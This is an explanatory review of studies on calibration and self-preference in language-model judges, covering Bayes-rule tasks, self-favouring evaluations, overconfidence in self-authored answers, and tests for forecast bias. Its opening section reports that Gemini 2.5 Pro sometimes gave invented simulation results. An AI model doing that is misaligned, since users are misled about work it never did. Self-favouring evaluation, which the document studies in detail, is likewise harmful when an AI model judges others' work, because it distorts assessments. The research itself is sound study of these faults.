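Filbry and colleagues tested computational noise more cleanly than LifeEval did, because they gave the same models the same problems with reasoning off and on. In their simulated laboratory, a model uses the results of up to six experiments to identify which of eight invented proteins it is studying. The prompt states the prior probabilities and how likely each protein is to produce each result, so Bayes' rule gives an exact answer.

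The models' probabilities were far from correct with reasoning off. With reasoning on, the three models that allow it came close to the exact answer however many experiments they had seen, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. The earlier errors therefore came from failing to calculate the answer, not from missing information. Ma and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-5 Mini, whose reasoning they could reduce but not switch off. It estimated distances from long written descriptions of a path almost perfectly, while most models did badly.

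This supports the claim that computational noise is large, but not the claim that models allow for it sensibly. A judge that knows its calculation is unreliable should stay closer to the stated prior. With reasoning off, the newer models often picked the right protein but gave it either too little probability or too much, and giving it too much is the opposite of shrinkage.

The problem is clearer in a harder version of the task, where the exact answer requires a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one but could not run it, and sometimes reported invented results instead of falling back on the prior. When Filbry and colleagues let the model run code, its error fell almost to zero.

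Newer models do very well on simpler problems of this kind. Jhang gave models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash the base rate of a condition and the accuracy of a test for it, and the models' answers were almost exact. For example, if 1% of cases have the condition, and the test detects 90% of them but gives a false alarm in 10% of the others, a positive result means an 8.3% chance of having the condition.

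These problems supply every number needed, whereas LifeEval also requires a model to remember or estimate death rates. Michael and colleagues tested only models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may have much smaller slopes on LifeEval. They also used only one unusual task, and the slopes may differ on other kinds of questions.

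## Whether models favour their own answers

Noise in a judge's calculations can also make it seem to favour its own answers. Developers often have a language model judge which of two answers is better, and sometimes the judge wrote one of them. A judge shows self-preference if it tends to favour its own answers over another model's. This would fit with models' flattering descriptions of their own behaviour and their tendency to expect to win debates. But a judge may also pick its own answer because that answer is better, or because it can't tell which answer is better.

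### How an impartial judge can seem to favour itself

Suppose a judge can only partly tell good answers from bad ones. In each comparison, it gives the better answer a 70% chance of being better and the worse answer 30%, whoever wrote them. The judge is impartial, but its uncertainty pulls these percentages toward 50%, so it gives its own answers a 30% chance of being better even when they are worse.

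Researchers can measure bias as a judge's average vote for its own answers minus the share of questions on which its own answer really is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split this figure into unearned credit and unrecognised merit:

bias = unearned credit − unrecognised merit

unearned credit = share of own answers that are worse × average vote for them

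unrecognised merit = share of own answers that are better × average vote against them

Here is what happens when a weak model and a strong model both judge in the impartial way just described.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions on which its own answer is better | 30% | 70% |
| Average vote for its own answer | 42% | 58% |
| Unearned credit | 0.7 × 30 = 21 points | 0.3 × 30 = 9 points |
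| Unrecognised merit | 0.3 × 30 = 9 points | 0.7 × 30 = 21 points |
| Measured bias | +12 points | −12 points |

The weak model seems to flatter itself and the strong one seems too modest, although both treat every author alike.

Some studies count only the votes a judge gives to its own worse answers, because these votes do the harm, but this makes the problem worse. The impartial judge gives those answers 30%, and could reach zero only if it were never unsure. Selecting the questions on which the judge's answer was worse is another way of sorting by truth, and these are probably the questions on which it is least able to recognise a good answer. A model that can't solve a maths problem may not recognise a correct solution, and may even be confident in its wrong answer because it makes the same mistake when judging as it did when answering. To show self-preference, researchers have to show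 that the judge wouldn't back an equally bad answer from another source.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues built a control that does this one question at a time. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer from another model. They then found other models whose answers had also lost to that reference answer, and asked the judge to compare each of these with it. The judge's self-preference is the surplus:

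surplus = vote for own worse answer − vote for another model's worse answer

They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the votes, because the order often affects which answer a judge favours. For maths, code and multiple-choice questions, they could check which answers were correct. For translation and other open-ended tasks, they relied on other models' judgements.

They used this control to rerun four earlier studies of self-preference, with nine datasets and sixteen judges. These examples show the range of results. The third column is derived from the other two.

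| Judge | Task | Vote for own worse answer | Vote for others' worse answers | Surplus in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Following instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Short programs | 22.9% | 22.9% | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Truthfulness | 37.6% | 28.5% | +9.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Exam questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
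| Gemma 2 9B | Following instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |

The smallest Qwen model gave its own worse answers 49.8% of the vote, but its choices were close to random and it gave other models' worse answers about the same share. The 49.8% figure alone therefore doesn't show that it favoured itself. Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, gave its own worse answers to instructions more than twice the share it gave other models' worse answers.

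The paper describes its main figure, 89.6%, in two incompatible ways. The abstract says that the results that remain statistically significant cover 89.6% of all self-preference, which would mean that most of it survives the control. The introduction says that uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of it on average, which would mean that most of it disappears. The results support the introduction. The percentage reductions in individual results under the control average 89.6% across the 50 results outside news summarisation, and about 93.5% when the four news results are included.

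Averaging percentages is a little misleading here, because a surplus below zero counts as a reduction of more than 100% and offsets a real surplus elsewhere. The judges in those 50 results gave an average vote of about 39% to their own worse answers and about 34% to other models' worse answers. The surplus remained statistically significant in 28 of all 54 results, and in those 28 it ranged from 1 to 23 percentage points. So most of what earlier studies measured was uncertainty, but some judges favour their own answers by a wide margin.

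Larger models often had larger surpluses. On exam questions, the surplus rose steadily with size among the Qwen2.5 models, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 points for the 72B model. If the surplus were leftover noise, we would expect it to shrink with size, since larger models usually judge better. But larger models also get fewer questions wrong, so their figures are based on fewer wrong answers (50 for the 72B model, compared with 173 for the 3B model).

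If noisy calculation caused the surplus, reasoning before the verdict should shrink it, as it shrank errors in the tests with known probabilities. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent effect. On exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B had a surplus of 9.7 points with reasoning and 23.3 without it, but on maths problems, Qwen2.5 14B had a surplus of 18.4 points with reasoning and −2.8 without it.

### What matching on correctness leaves out

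A judge can find one wrong answer more plausible than another. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A, but the judge chose B because of a false belief and another model chose C. The judge will rate B above C. It would do so even if the other model had written B and the judge had written nothing, so the higher rating comes from the false belief rather than from authorship.

Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by keeping only cases where the other model had given the same wrong answer as the judge. On the maths, code and exam questions together, eight of the eleven judges then had an average surplus at or below zero. The other three still favoured their own versions, each by more than three standard errors: Llama 3.3 70B by 13 points, Qwen2.5 32B by 12 and Qwen2.5 72B by 8. The exact sizes are less certain, because the averages published with this check differ slightly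 from the main results, and for Gemma 2 27B they differ in sign.

A false belief about the answer can't explain those three surpluses, because both versions reach the same answer. They still differ in reasoning and wording, and a judge may prefer its own version because it favours that style of argument. This preference is a bias if the style is unrelated to whether the answer is right, and it can arise without the judge recognising the answer as its own.

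Matching is harder for open-ended work, where "worse than the reference" can mean slightly or much worse. When grading news summaries, for example, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored their own worse summaries 18 to 23 points lower than other models' worse summaries. They may have disfavoured their own work, but a simpler explanation is that the other summaries were better, since GPT-4's were compared with those of newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. If so, poor matching could also have hidden some self-preference in other results.

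Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to match quality more closely. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the answers of 20 other models to 100 everyday requests, and kept pairs whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, and the researchers counted how often it chose that answer in both presentation orders. As a baseline, they subtracted how often it chose a particular answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

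Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%. These results suggest that self-preference is not universal.

Yang and colleagues' baseline can't remove the effect of general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although they argue that it does. Suppose a judge always prefers the longer answer. When neither answer is its own, the one the researchers picked out is the longer one about half the time, so the baseline is 50%. If the judge also writes long answers, it may choose its own 80% of the time, and the 30-point gap comes entirely from its preference for length. The baseline does remove the effect of indecision, because a judge whose choice often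 changes with the order of the answers scores low on both measures. The large gaps in both directions are therefore unlikely to be noise, but they may reflect general preferences more than authorship.

### Medical judges that rank their own answers higher

Another way to control for quality is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one. For every answer, the researchers subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other models did.

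We can recover the average ranks behind this figure from the published results.

| Model | Rank from outside judges | Rank from itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 |
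| Qwen3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 |

The differences are not equally informative. Opus's was almost as large as it could be, because the outside judges ranked its answers second on average and Opus ranked them first almost every time. The Qwen models could have ranked their own answers much higher than the outside judges did, but they raised them by less than Opus did.

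An impartial judge that is poor at telling good answers from bad ones would rank every answer closer to the middle rank of 4.5. This could explain why the two Qwen models ranked their own weak answers higher than the outside judges did. It can't explain the results for Opus, Terra or Gemini Flash, which moved their own answers away from the middle and toward first place. It also doesn't fully explain the results for Qwen3.5 122B. In a second experiment, the models ranked simulated consultations with patients. When the judges saw only the first two turns, Qwen3.5 122B's consultations ranked best overall, and it still ranked them 0.62 places higher than the outside judges did.

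Ansari and colleagues' measure removes differences in quality, but not differences of opinion. Suppose two doctors disagree about the best treatment for a condition. Each recommends the treatment they believe in and ranks their own advice first. Neither favours themselves, because each would give the same rank to a stranger who recommended the same treatment. One of them must be wrong, but the error is about medicine rather than a bias towards their own advice. Judges who disagree about what makes an answer useful or complete would likewise rank their own answers first without favouring themselves.

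Shared opinions or style seem to explain much of the preference. On average, judges ranked the two answers from their own company's models 1.27 places higher than judges from other companies did. Ansari and colleagues point out that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, but we can estimate the two parts separately by combining it with the figure of 1.22. Compared with judges from other companies, a model ranked its own answer about 1.4 places higher and its sibling's answer about 1.2 places higher. If models favoured only their own answers, the second figure should be close to zero.

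Telling the judges who wrote each answer also made little difference, reducing the average preference from 1.24 to 1.15 places on a sample of 200 questions. The preference therefore does not come from knowing the author's name, although a model might still recognise its own writing without a name.

A model's rankings can show more reliably than its scores whether it favours its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the outside judges did, yet it ranked them above 94% of its rivals' answers. The likely reason is that Terra gives low scores to all answers, not just its own.

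Ansari and colleagues had not finished checking the rankings against physicians' views. That check would show whether a model is wrong to rank its own answers highly. If physicians also usually ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers first or second, the outside judges would be wrong rather than the model.

### Predictions that an experiment can check

A judge's opinion of its own work is easier to assess if the work has a measurable result. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs. The models carried out the changes, and the researchers measured how much each change improved or worsened the program's score. These three models and two others predicted the new score from the code and a description of the change, without being told which model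 had proposed it.

To measure self-preference, the researchers fitted a line to each model's predictions to allow for its general optimism, and recorded how far each prediction lay above that line. They then compared this distance with the other four models' distances for the same idea. Any average favouritism was small. On average, models were 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic about their own ideas than the other models were, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.08. One standard deviation here is the typical spread of real results on the same task.

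In this study, as in the medical one, several models judge the same piece of work, so the quality of the work can't explain a difference between them. Unlike the medical study, this one also corrects for each model's general optimism, and the models predict a number that an experiment can check. A medical judge has to decide what makes an answer good, and its own answer already reflects its view. Models that predict a test score have less room to disagree about what counts as good. The contrast between 1.22 places in the medical study and 0.01 standard deviations in this one suggests that models favour their own work more when quality is a matter of opinion. It doesn't prove this, because the studies also differ in the models, the subject and the form of the judgment.

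The average could also hide a different bias. The researchers asked for changes that would improve the score in half the cases and for plausible changes that would worsen it in the other half. A model that was overconfident that its changes would have the intended effect would overestimate both the gains and the losses, and these errors would cancel out in the average. The result therefore shows that models do not simply favour their own ideas. Testing for this overconfidence would require analysing the two kinds of change separately.

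Bansal and colleagues also conclude that all five models underestimate how much an idea will change the score. When the real change was one standard deviation, Claude Opus 5.5, the best predictor, predicted a change of only 0.61. But this sorts the ideas by their true results, which makes even rational predictions look too small. If we sort by prediction instead, the average real change for each unit of predicted change is

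slope of truth on prediction = R² ÷ slope of prediction on truth

where R² is the square of the correlation between predictions and results.

| Model | Slope of prediction on truth | R² | Slope of truth on prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.62 |

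The last column would be 1 for a rational forecaster. All five models are below that. For example, when Opus predicted a change of one standard deviation, the real change averaged about 0.8 standard deviations. The models should have shrunk their predictions more. Random variation between training runs can't explain this, because it averages out when we sort by prediction.

### Changing only the author

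The cleanest test of self-preference has the same judge evaluate the same work and changes only the apparent author. This is easy with chat models, because a researcher can place the work in either a user turn or a model turn.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* used this method on six open-weight models. The researchers placed an answer to an exam question either in the model's turn or in the user's turn, then asked how likely it was to be correct. They measured confidence in three ways. When the answer was in the model's turn, the following figures rose:

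- the probability of the word "true" when the researchers asked whether the answer was correct, by 16 points
- the percentage the model stated, by 18 points
- its rating on a scale from "very low" to "very high", by 27 points

The effect varied widely between models. The stated percentage rose by 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B but by 35 points for Qwen3 30B. For GPT-5.2, the one commercial model in the study, the three measures rose by 8, 11 and 22 points.

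The question and the answer were the same in both versions, so neither difficulty nor the plausibility of the answer can explain the increase in confidence. Sycophancy can't explain it either, since it would raise confidence in the user's answers. The prompts did differ slightly in other ways. For example, one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", but this wording also indicates whose answer it is.

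Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, instead varied the identity the judge was given. They told GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash either their true names or the name of a rival, and asked them to rate job candidates and products. In one test, each candidate had praised one AI model and been dismissive of another. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated the candidate who praised ChatGPT at 5.17 out of 7 and the one who praised Gemini at 4.98. When it was told it was Gemini, it rated them at 5.05 and 5.12 respectively.

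GPT-4o's preference followed the identity it had been given, even when that identity was false. Private knowledge of its own quality can't justify this, because a false name gives the model no such knowledge. The effect is small, though, and it concerns attitudes to a name, not judgments of answers. A model may also treat the name as a role to play. Lehr and colleagues told the models to be neutral and saw little change. This is evidence against role-playing but doesn't rule it out, because the models were still instructed to be ChatGPT.

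### Whether having chosen an answer is evidence for it

Arguably, a model should be more confident in an answer that appears in its own turn. If the model chose that answer, it presumably had some reason to, whereas it has no information about the user's reasons.

This argument is good when the reasons for an answer are no longer available. Someone who finds a note in their own handwriting that reads "take the northern route" should probably trust it, even if they have forgotten why they wrote it. Similarly, if a model reasoned at length and no longer has access to that reasoning, its answer may be the only trace of the evidence.

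The argument is much weaker when the model can still see the question and gave its answer without any written reasoning. Suppose it calculates a 60% chance that A is right and a 40% chance that B is, then picks its answer at random with those probabilities, as language models often do. If it picks A, the chance that A is right is still 60%, because the choice adds nothing that the model couldn't work out again from the question.

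The choice can still add information if the calculation is noisy, because it works like a second opinion. If two independent judgments between two options are each right 75% of the time, they are right 90% of the time when they agree. But two judgments by the same model rest on the same knowledge and tend to repeat the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence.

In the authorship study, the defence fails for most of the exam answers because the models had not chosen them. The researchers put each of the four options in the model's turn in a separate conversation, so at least three of the four were not the answer the model would have picked. On average, the model's confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure, compared with between 135% and 243% when the same options came from a user.

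Totals above 100% do not by themselves refute the defence, because the model had apparently chosen a different option in each conversation. A model that relied only on knowing that it is right about 75% of the time would say 75% in all four conversations, for a total of 300%. But it would be ignoring the question, which it could still see and which often showed that the option was wrong.

The questions without listed options are a fairer test, because the paper describes the answers to them as self-generated. On exam questions of this kind, putting the answer in the model's turn instead of the user's raised confidence by 8 to 20 points and expected calibration error by 6 to 18 points, so nearly all the added confidence was error. If the extra confidence had come from real evidence, the models should have been underconfident when the answers came from a user and better calibrated when the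 same answers appeared as their own.

### Changing one's mind

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of choices the model had actually made. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities. A second prompt then either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". This prompt also included advice from another model and that model's stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could decide whether it agreed, disagreed or gave no answer.

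The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the first answer was visible and the adviser gave no answer, the model never changed it.

The lower rate doesn't show a bias by itself. A model that picks at random between options it rates at 60% and 40% will give a different answer 48% of the time if asked twice. Nobody gains from these changes, so sticking to the first answer could be sensible. But a model can't justify becoming more confident in an answer because it can see that it gave it. Kumaran and colleagues found this increase in confidence too, and they measured it from the probabilities the model gave to the two options, not from how confident it sounded. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* also reports evaluations that support earlier choices, in tests of 19 models.

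The response to advice shows a different fault. Kumaran and colleagues compared the model with an ideal observer that applies Bayes' rule to the model's first confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. Suppose the model is 70% confident and the adviser is right 70% of the time. If the adviser disagrees, confidence should fall to

0.7 × 0.3 ÷ (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 50%

If the adviser agrees, it should rise to

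0.7 × 0.7 ÷ (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 84%

Disagreement should therefore lower the model's confidence by 20 points, and agreement should raise it by about 14. A larger response to disagreement is not in itself a mistake, so the researchers divided each change in confidence by the change the ideal observer would make. In the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and their co-authors report that models gave too much weight to opposing advice, and that the pattern held across several models and kinds of question.

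Part of the difference between the two responses could be rational. The model was told in the prompt that the adviser had been trained on exactly the same data, so it could expect the adviser to make many of the same mistakes, which would make agreement weaker evidence. For example, suppose each is right 70% of the time, with both right on 60% of questions and both wrong on 20%. Agreement should then raise the model's confidence from 70% to only 75%, while disagreement should still lower it to 50%. Shared mistakes can therefore justify a weak response to agreement, but not a response to disagreement that is larger than the ideal observer's.

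The models became too confident in an answer when they saw that it was their own, and lost too much confidence in it when an adviser disagreed. These two faults also undermine the defence that a model is confident in its choice because it had good reasons for it, since a model with good reasons should hold on to its answer when challenged.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers follow the evidence and whether the answer is correct. The confidence it states in words depends more on how ready it is to commit to the answer, so it may partly express something other than belief. This could explain why placing an answer in the model's own turn raised the confidence it stated in words more than the probability it gave to "true". But that probability rose too, so a habit of speaking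 with commitment can't explain the whole effect.

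## Separating priors, information, noise and incentives from bias

Suppose a model, like the first one in the opening case, estimates its test scores from a prior averaging 60 and a noisy impression of each test, but then adds 5 points to every estimate. Self-flattery could cause this. A mistaken belief that scores average about 76 would have the same effect, because the prior gets a weight of 0.31, and 0.31 × 16 is about 5. The best estimate would also be 5 points higher if guessing a point too low were penalized 2.65 times as heavily as guessing a point too high. Under all three explanations, the model would give the same estimate for any given impression, so more estimates of the same kind couldn't tell them apart.

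Someone who can freely choose the prior and the penalty can defend almost any pattern of reports as rational. Economists call this an identification problem. *Rationally misplaced confidence* (Lemoine, 2024) notes that rationality requires people to update by Bayes' rule but doesn't determine their priors. A defence based on a prior, a noisy signal or a penalty is therefore convincing only if researchers have measured that factor separately from the reports being defended.

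### Regressing the truth on the report

Researchers can find many faults without knowing the cause. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, proposed fitting a line that predicts outcomes from forecasts:

truth = a + b × report + error

If the prior is correct and the reports are the best estimates under squared error, then a is 0 and b is 1. The test sorts cases by report, so shrinkage alone doesn't count against the judge.

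Three models take tests with an average score of 60 and a standard deviation of 15. Model A is the rational model from the opening case. Model B has a better signal, with a typical error of 5 points instead of 10, but still gives it A's weight of 0.69 when the rational weight is 0.9. Model C adds 5 points to A's estimates because it favours itself.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
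| Average report when the true score is 90 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
| Average true score when the report is 80 | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Average error over all tests | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| Slope (b) | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Intercept (a) | 0 | −18 | −5 |
| Mean squared error | 69 | 33 | 94 |

On tests with a true score of 90, A and B look the same, and C looks the most accurate. The regression separates all three. B's slope is the weight its signal deserves divided by the weight it uses, or 0.9 ÷ 0.69. Its intercept of −18 is only the line's value at a report of zero. At a report of 60, the line gives −18 + 1.3 × 60, or 60.

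B also has the lowest mean squared error, although A is the rational one. B's signal is better by more than enough to make up for how badly B uses it, but the right weight would have reduced B's error from 33 to 22.5. Accuracy therefore doesn't show how well a judge uses its evidence.

B would pass a simpler test that checks only whether the errors average zero. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) explains that errors can cancel when a forecaster is consistently too high in some conditions and too low in others. In this idealised example, about 20 independent tests would usually be enough to detect either B's slope or C's offset.

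However, the regression tests several assumptions at once. A would fail it on a batch of unusually hard tests, because its prior doesn't describe them. *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) applied the test to surveys of US forecasters from 1968 onwards. The forecasters did very badly on inflation, which they tended to underestimate, and generally much better on other variables. Inflation was unusually high in the 1970s, so a prior based on calmer decades could explain at least some of the underestimate.

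### Errors the judge could have predicted

A judge can also pass the regression while ignoring useful evidence. For example, it might use a prior of 60 for both easy and hard tests even though it can tell them apart. Its slope is then about 1, and its overestimates on hard tests cancel its underestimates on easy ones.

A stricter rule catches this. Nothing the judge knew when it made its report should predict the error:

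average of (truth − report), given anything the judge knew = 0

If information available to the judge predicted its errors, the judge could have used that information to correct them. Researchers can check for this by regressing the errors on facts in the prompt, such as the subject of a question, the judge's past errors or whose work it is judging. If researchers test many such facts, some will predict the errors by chance, so they should confirm any pattern on new questions.

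*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models' price forecasts in a market experiment. GPT-3.5's average errors differed from zero at all four forecasting horizons, while GPT-4o did best at the shortest horizon. The paper also checked whether one error predicted the next, which is a stricter test because forecasts whose errors average zero can still be too high or too low many times in a row.

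Researchers have more control when they generate the data themselves. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) asked models to forecast series in which each value depends partly on the previous one:

next value = constant + ρ × current value + random shock

Suppose ρ is 0.6 and the current value is 10 points above the long-run average. The best forecast is 6 points above average for the next period, 3.6 points for two periods ahead and 0.8 points for five. A rational forecast therefore shrinks more toward the average at longer horizons.

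GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made largely rational forecasts for the next period but showed human-like biases at longer horizons. The models more likely failed to carry out the calculation for later periods than lacked information, because a forecaster who knows enough to predict the next period well can repeat the calculation for later ones.

### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (*Bias, Information, Noise*, 2021) developed a model that breaks down the error in forecasts of yes-or-no events. They illustrate it with a forecaster who predicts whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. With no other information, she should say 25%.

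- **Information:** If she learns the result of the first toss, she should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Her forecasts vary because she knows more.
- **Bias:** If she wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she says 60% or 0%, which averages 30% instead of 25%.
- **Noise:** If she mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one, she says 50% or 0%, but this variation has nothing to do with the outcome.

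In this example, the three quantities are

bias = average report − average outcome

information = covariance of reports with outcomes

noise = variance of reports − information

The full model defines bias and noise on an unbounded scale underlying the probabilities, because on a scale that ends at 0% and 100%, a large bias leaves less room for noise, which makes the two hard to separate.

By the same arithmetic, correct shrinkage turns noise into missing information. In the test-score example, the raw signal has a variance of 325 and a covariance of 225 with the true scores, which leaves 100 for noise. Model A shrinks correctly, and the variance of its estimates and their covariance with the true scores are both 156. Its estimates therefore contain no noise by this definition, even though its signal is noisy.

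Satopää and colleagues have to assume that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, because a forecaster who corrected for both would look just like someone with less information and no noise. For example, they estimated that untrained forecasters in one comparison had an information level of 0.34, where 1 is perfect knowledge, and a noise level of 0.91. If those forecasters had fully corrected for their noise, they would have looked just like noise-free forecasters with an information level of 0.34² ÷ (0.34 + 0.91), or about 0.09.

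The model's noise term thus includes failure to shrink enough, which is a genuine bias because it departs systematically from the rational benchmark. The model is poorly suited to describing the opposite fault, shrinking too much. Model B's estimates have a variance of 120 and a covariance of 156, which would mean a noise level of −36, but noise can't be negative in the model.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. One group had completed training meant to correct biases such as overconfidence. Among people working alone, the training improved the Brier score by 6.2% through less noise, but by only 0.8% through less bias. An intervention can therefore work for a reason its designers did not intend.

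Turtel and colleagues applied the same decomposition to the language model they trained to forecast news events. They trained five versions, each with a different scoring rule as the reward. Two of the rules are from the beta family. Beta(2,8) puts more weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%. The table gives each component's estimated contribution to the improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score. A negative number means the component got worse.

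| Scoring rule | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Reduced bias contributed the most under the first four rules. But bias in this model means only that forecasts are too high or too low on average, so the decomposition can't separate a faulty prior about how often such questions resolve "yes" from a distorted report.

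The differences between rules are less certain because most versions come from a single training run, but Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier versions three times. On average, the two ranked likely events above unlikely ones equally well, but the Brier versions still had more information, more bias and more noise.

Repeated answers help separate noise from bias. Taking the median of five forecasts lowered the untrained model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, but its expected calibration error hardly changed, from 0.110 to 0.107. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) similarly found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging therefore helps when a model's answers vary at random but does little to correct answers that are all too high.

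### Measuring the prior

A model may not use the prior it states when asked. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) inferred GPT-4's priors from chains of estimates instead of asking for them directly. In each of 100 chains, they gave GPT-4 the current age of a random man and asked how long he would live. They then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, asked again, and continued for 12 rounds.

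The starting age matters less with each round, and the predictions settle into the model's prior. To see why, suppose one prediction is a random draw from the prior, and the next signal x is a random draw based on that prediction. If the model then draws its next prediction t from its updated beliefs, the probability of that prediction is

Σ P(x) × P(t given x) = P(t)

The new prediction therefore has the same distribution as the prior, and so will every later one.

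For model A, a chain that starts at 100 would average 88 after one round, 79 after two and 60.5 after twelve. If the model drew its estimates at random from its updated beliefs, the estimates would end up with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, which is its prior.

The result is misleading if the model always gives its single best estimate. The chain still settles around 60, but with a standard deviation of only 9.6. A researcher who took this distribution as the prior would give the signal a weight of 0.48 instead of 0.69, and would accept too much shrinkage as rational.

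Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, describe a more serious failure. In one task, a model sees the results of ten coin tosses and predicts the number of heads in the next 100. Suppose it repeats the observed proportion, so that 7 heads in 10 leads to a prediction of 70, and each prediction sets the odds for the next ten tosses. Random variation eventually produces ten heads or ten tails, and every later prediction is then the same. The researcher might conclude that the model expects all coins to be completely biased, although it isn't using a prior.

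Cui and Yu's remedy is to start the chains from different values. If the results depend on the starting value, they don't reveal a prior. GPT-4o mini failed this check on coin tosses, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B passed. All the models they tested passed on life expectancy. But passing doesn't prove that the results match the prior. If a model always gives its best estimate, its chains also settle in the same place from any start, and their spread is too narrow.

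Self-flattery can also distort the inferred prior. Model C adds 5 points to its estimate in every round, so its chain settles at about 76 instead of 60. From that chain, a researcher would infer exactly the mistaken prior that makes C's estimates look rational. Evidence for a prior therefore has to come from something other than the reports under suspicion, such as scores on earlier tests the model has seen.

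Another check is whether the inferred prior predicts new judgments. Zhu and Griffiths tested this on GPT-4's judgments of how strongly one thing causes another. For causes that make an effect more likely, predictions using the inferred prior correlated at 0.86 with GPT-4's judgments, versus 0.85 for a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the inferred prior had a slightly larger typical error. The inferred prior was therefore useful, but these judgments only weakly confirm it.

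Researchers can avoid the problem by stating the prior in the prompt, as Filbry and colleagues did in their simulated laboratory. They also applied Bayes' rule to the results of the experiments each model had chosen. This gives the best conclusion the model could have drawn from its evidence, so a model that chose uninformative experiments isn't treated as having drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

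Researchers couldn't calculate an outside benchmark for a guessing game about animals, so they built a benchmark from each model's own probabilities for the answers to individual questions. This tests whether a model's conclusions follow from its own assumptions, but not whether those assumptions are true.

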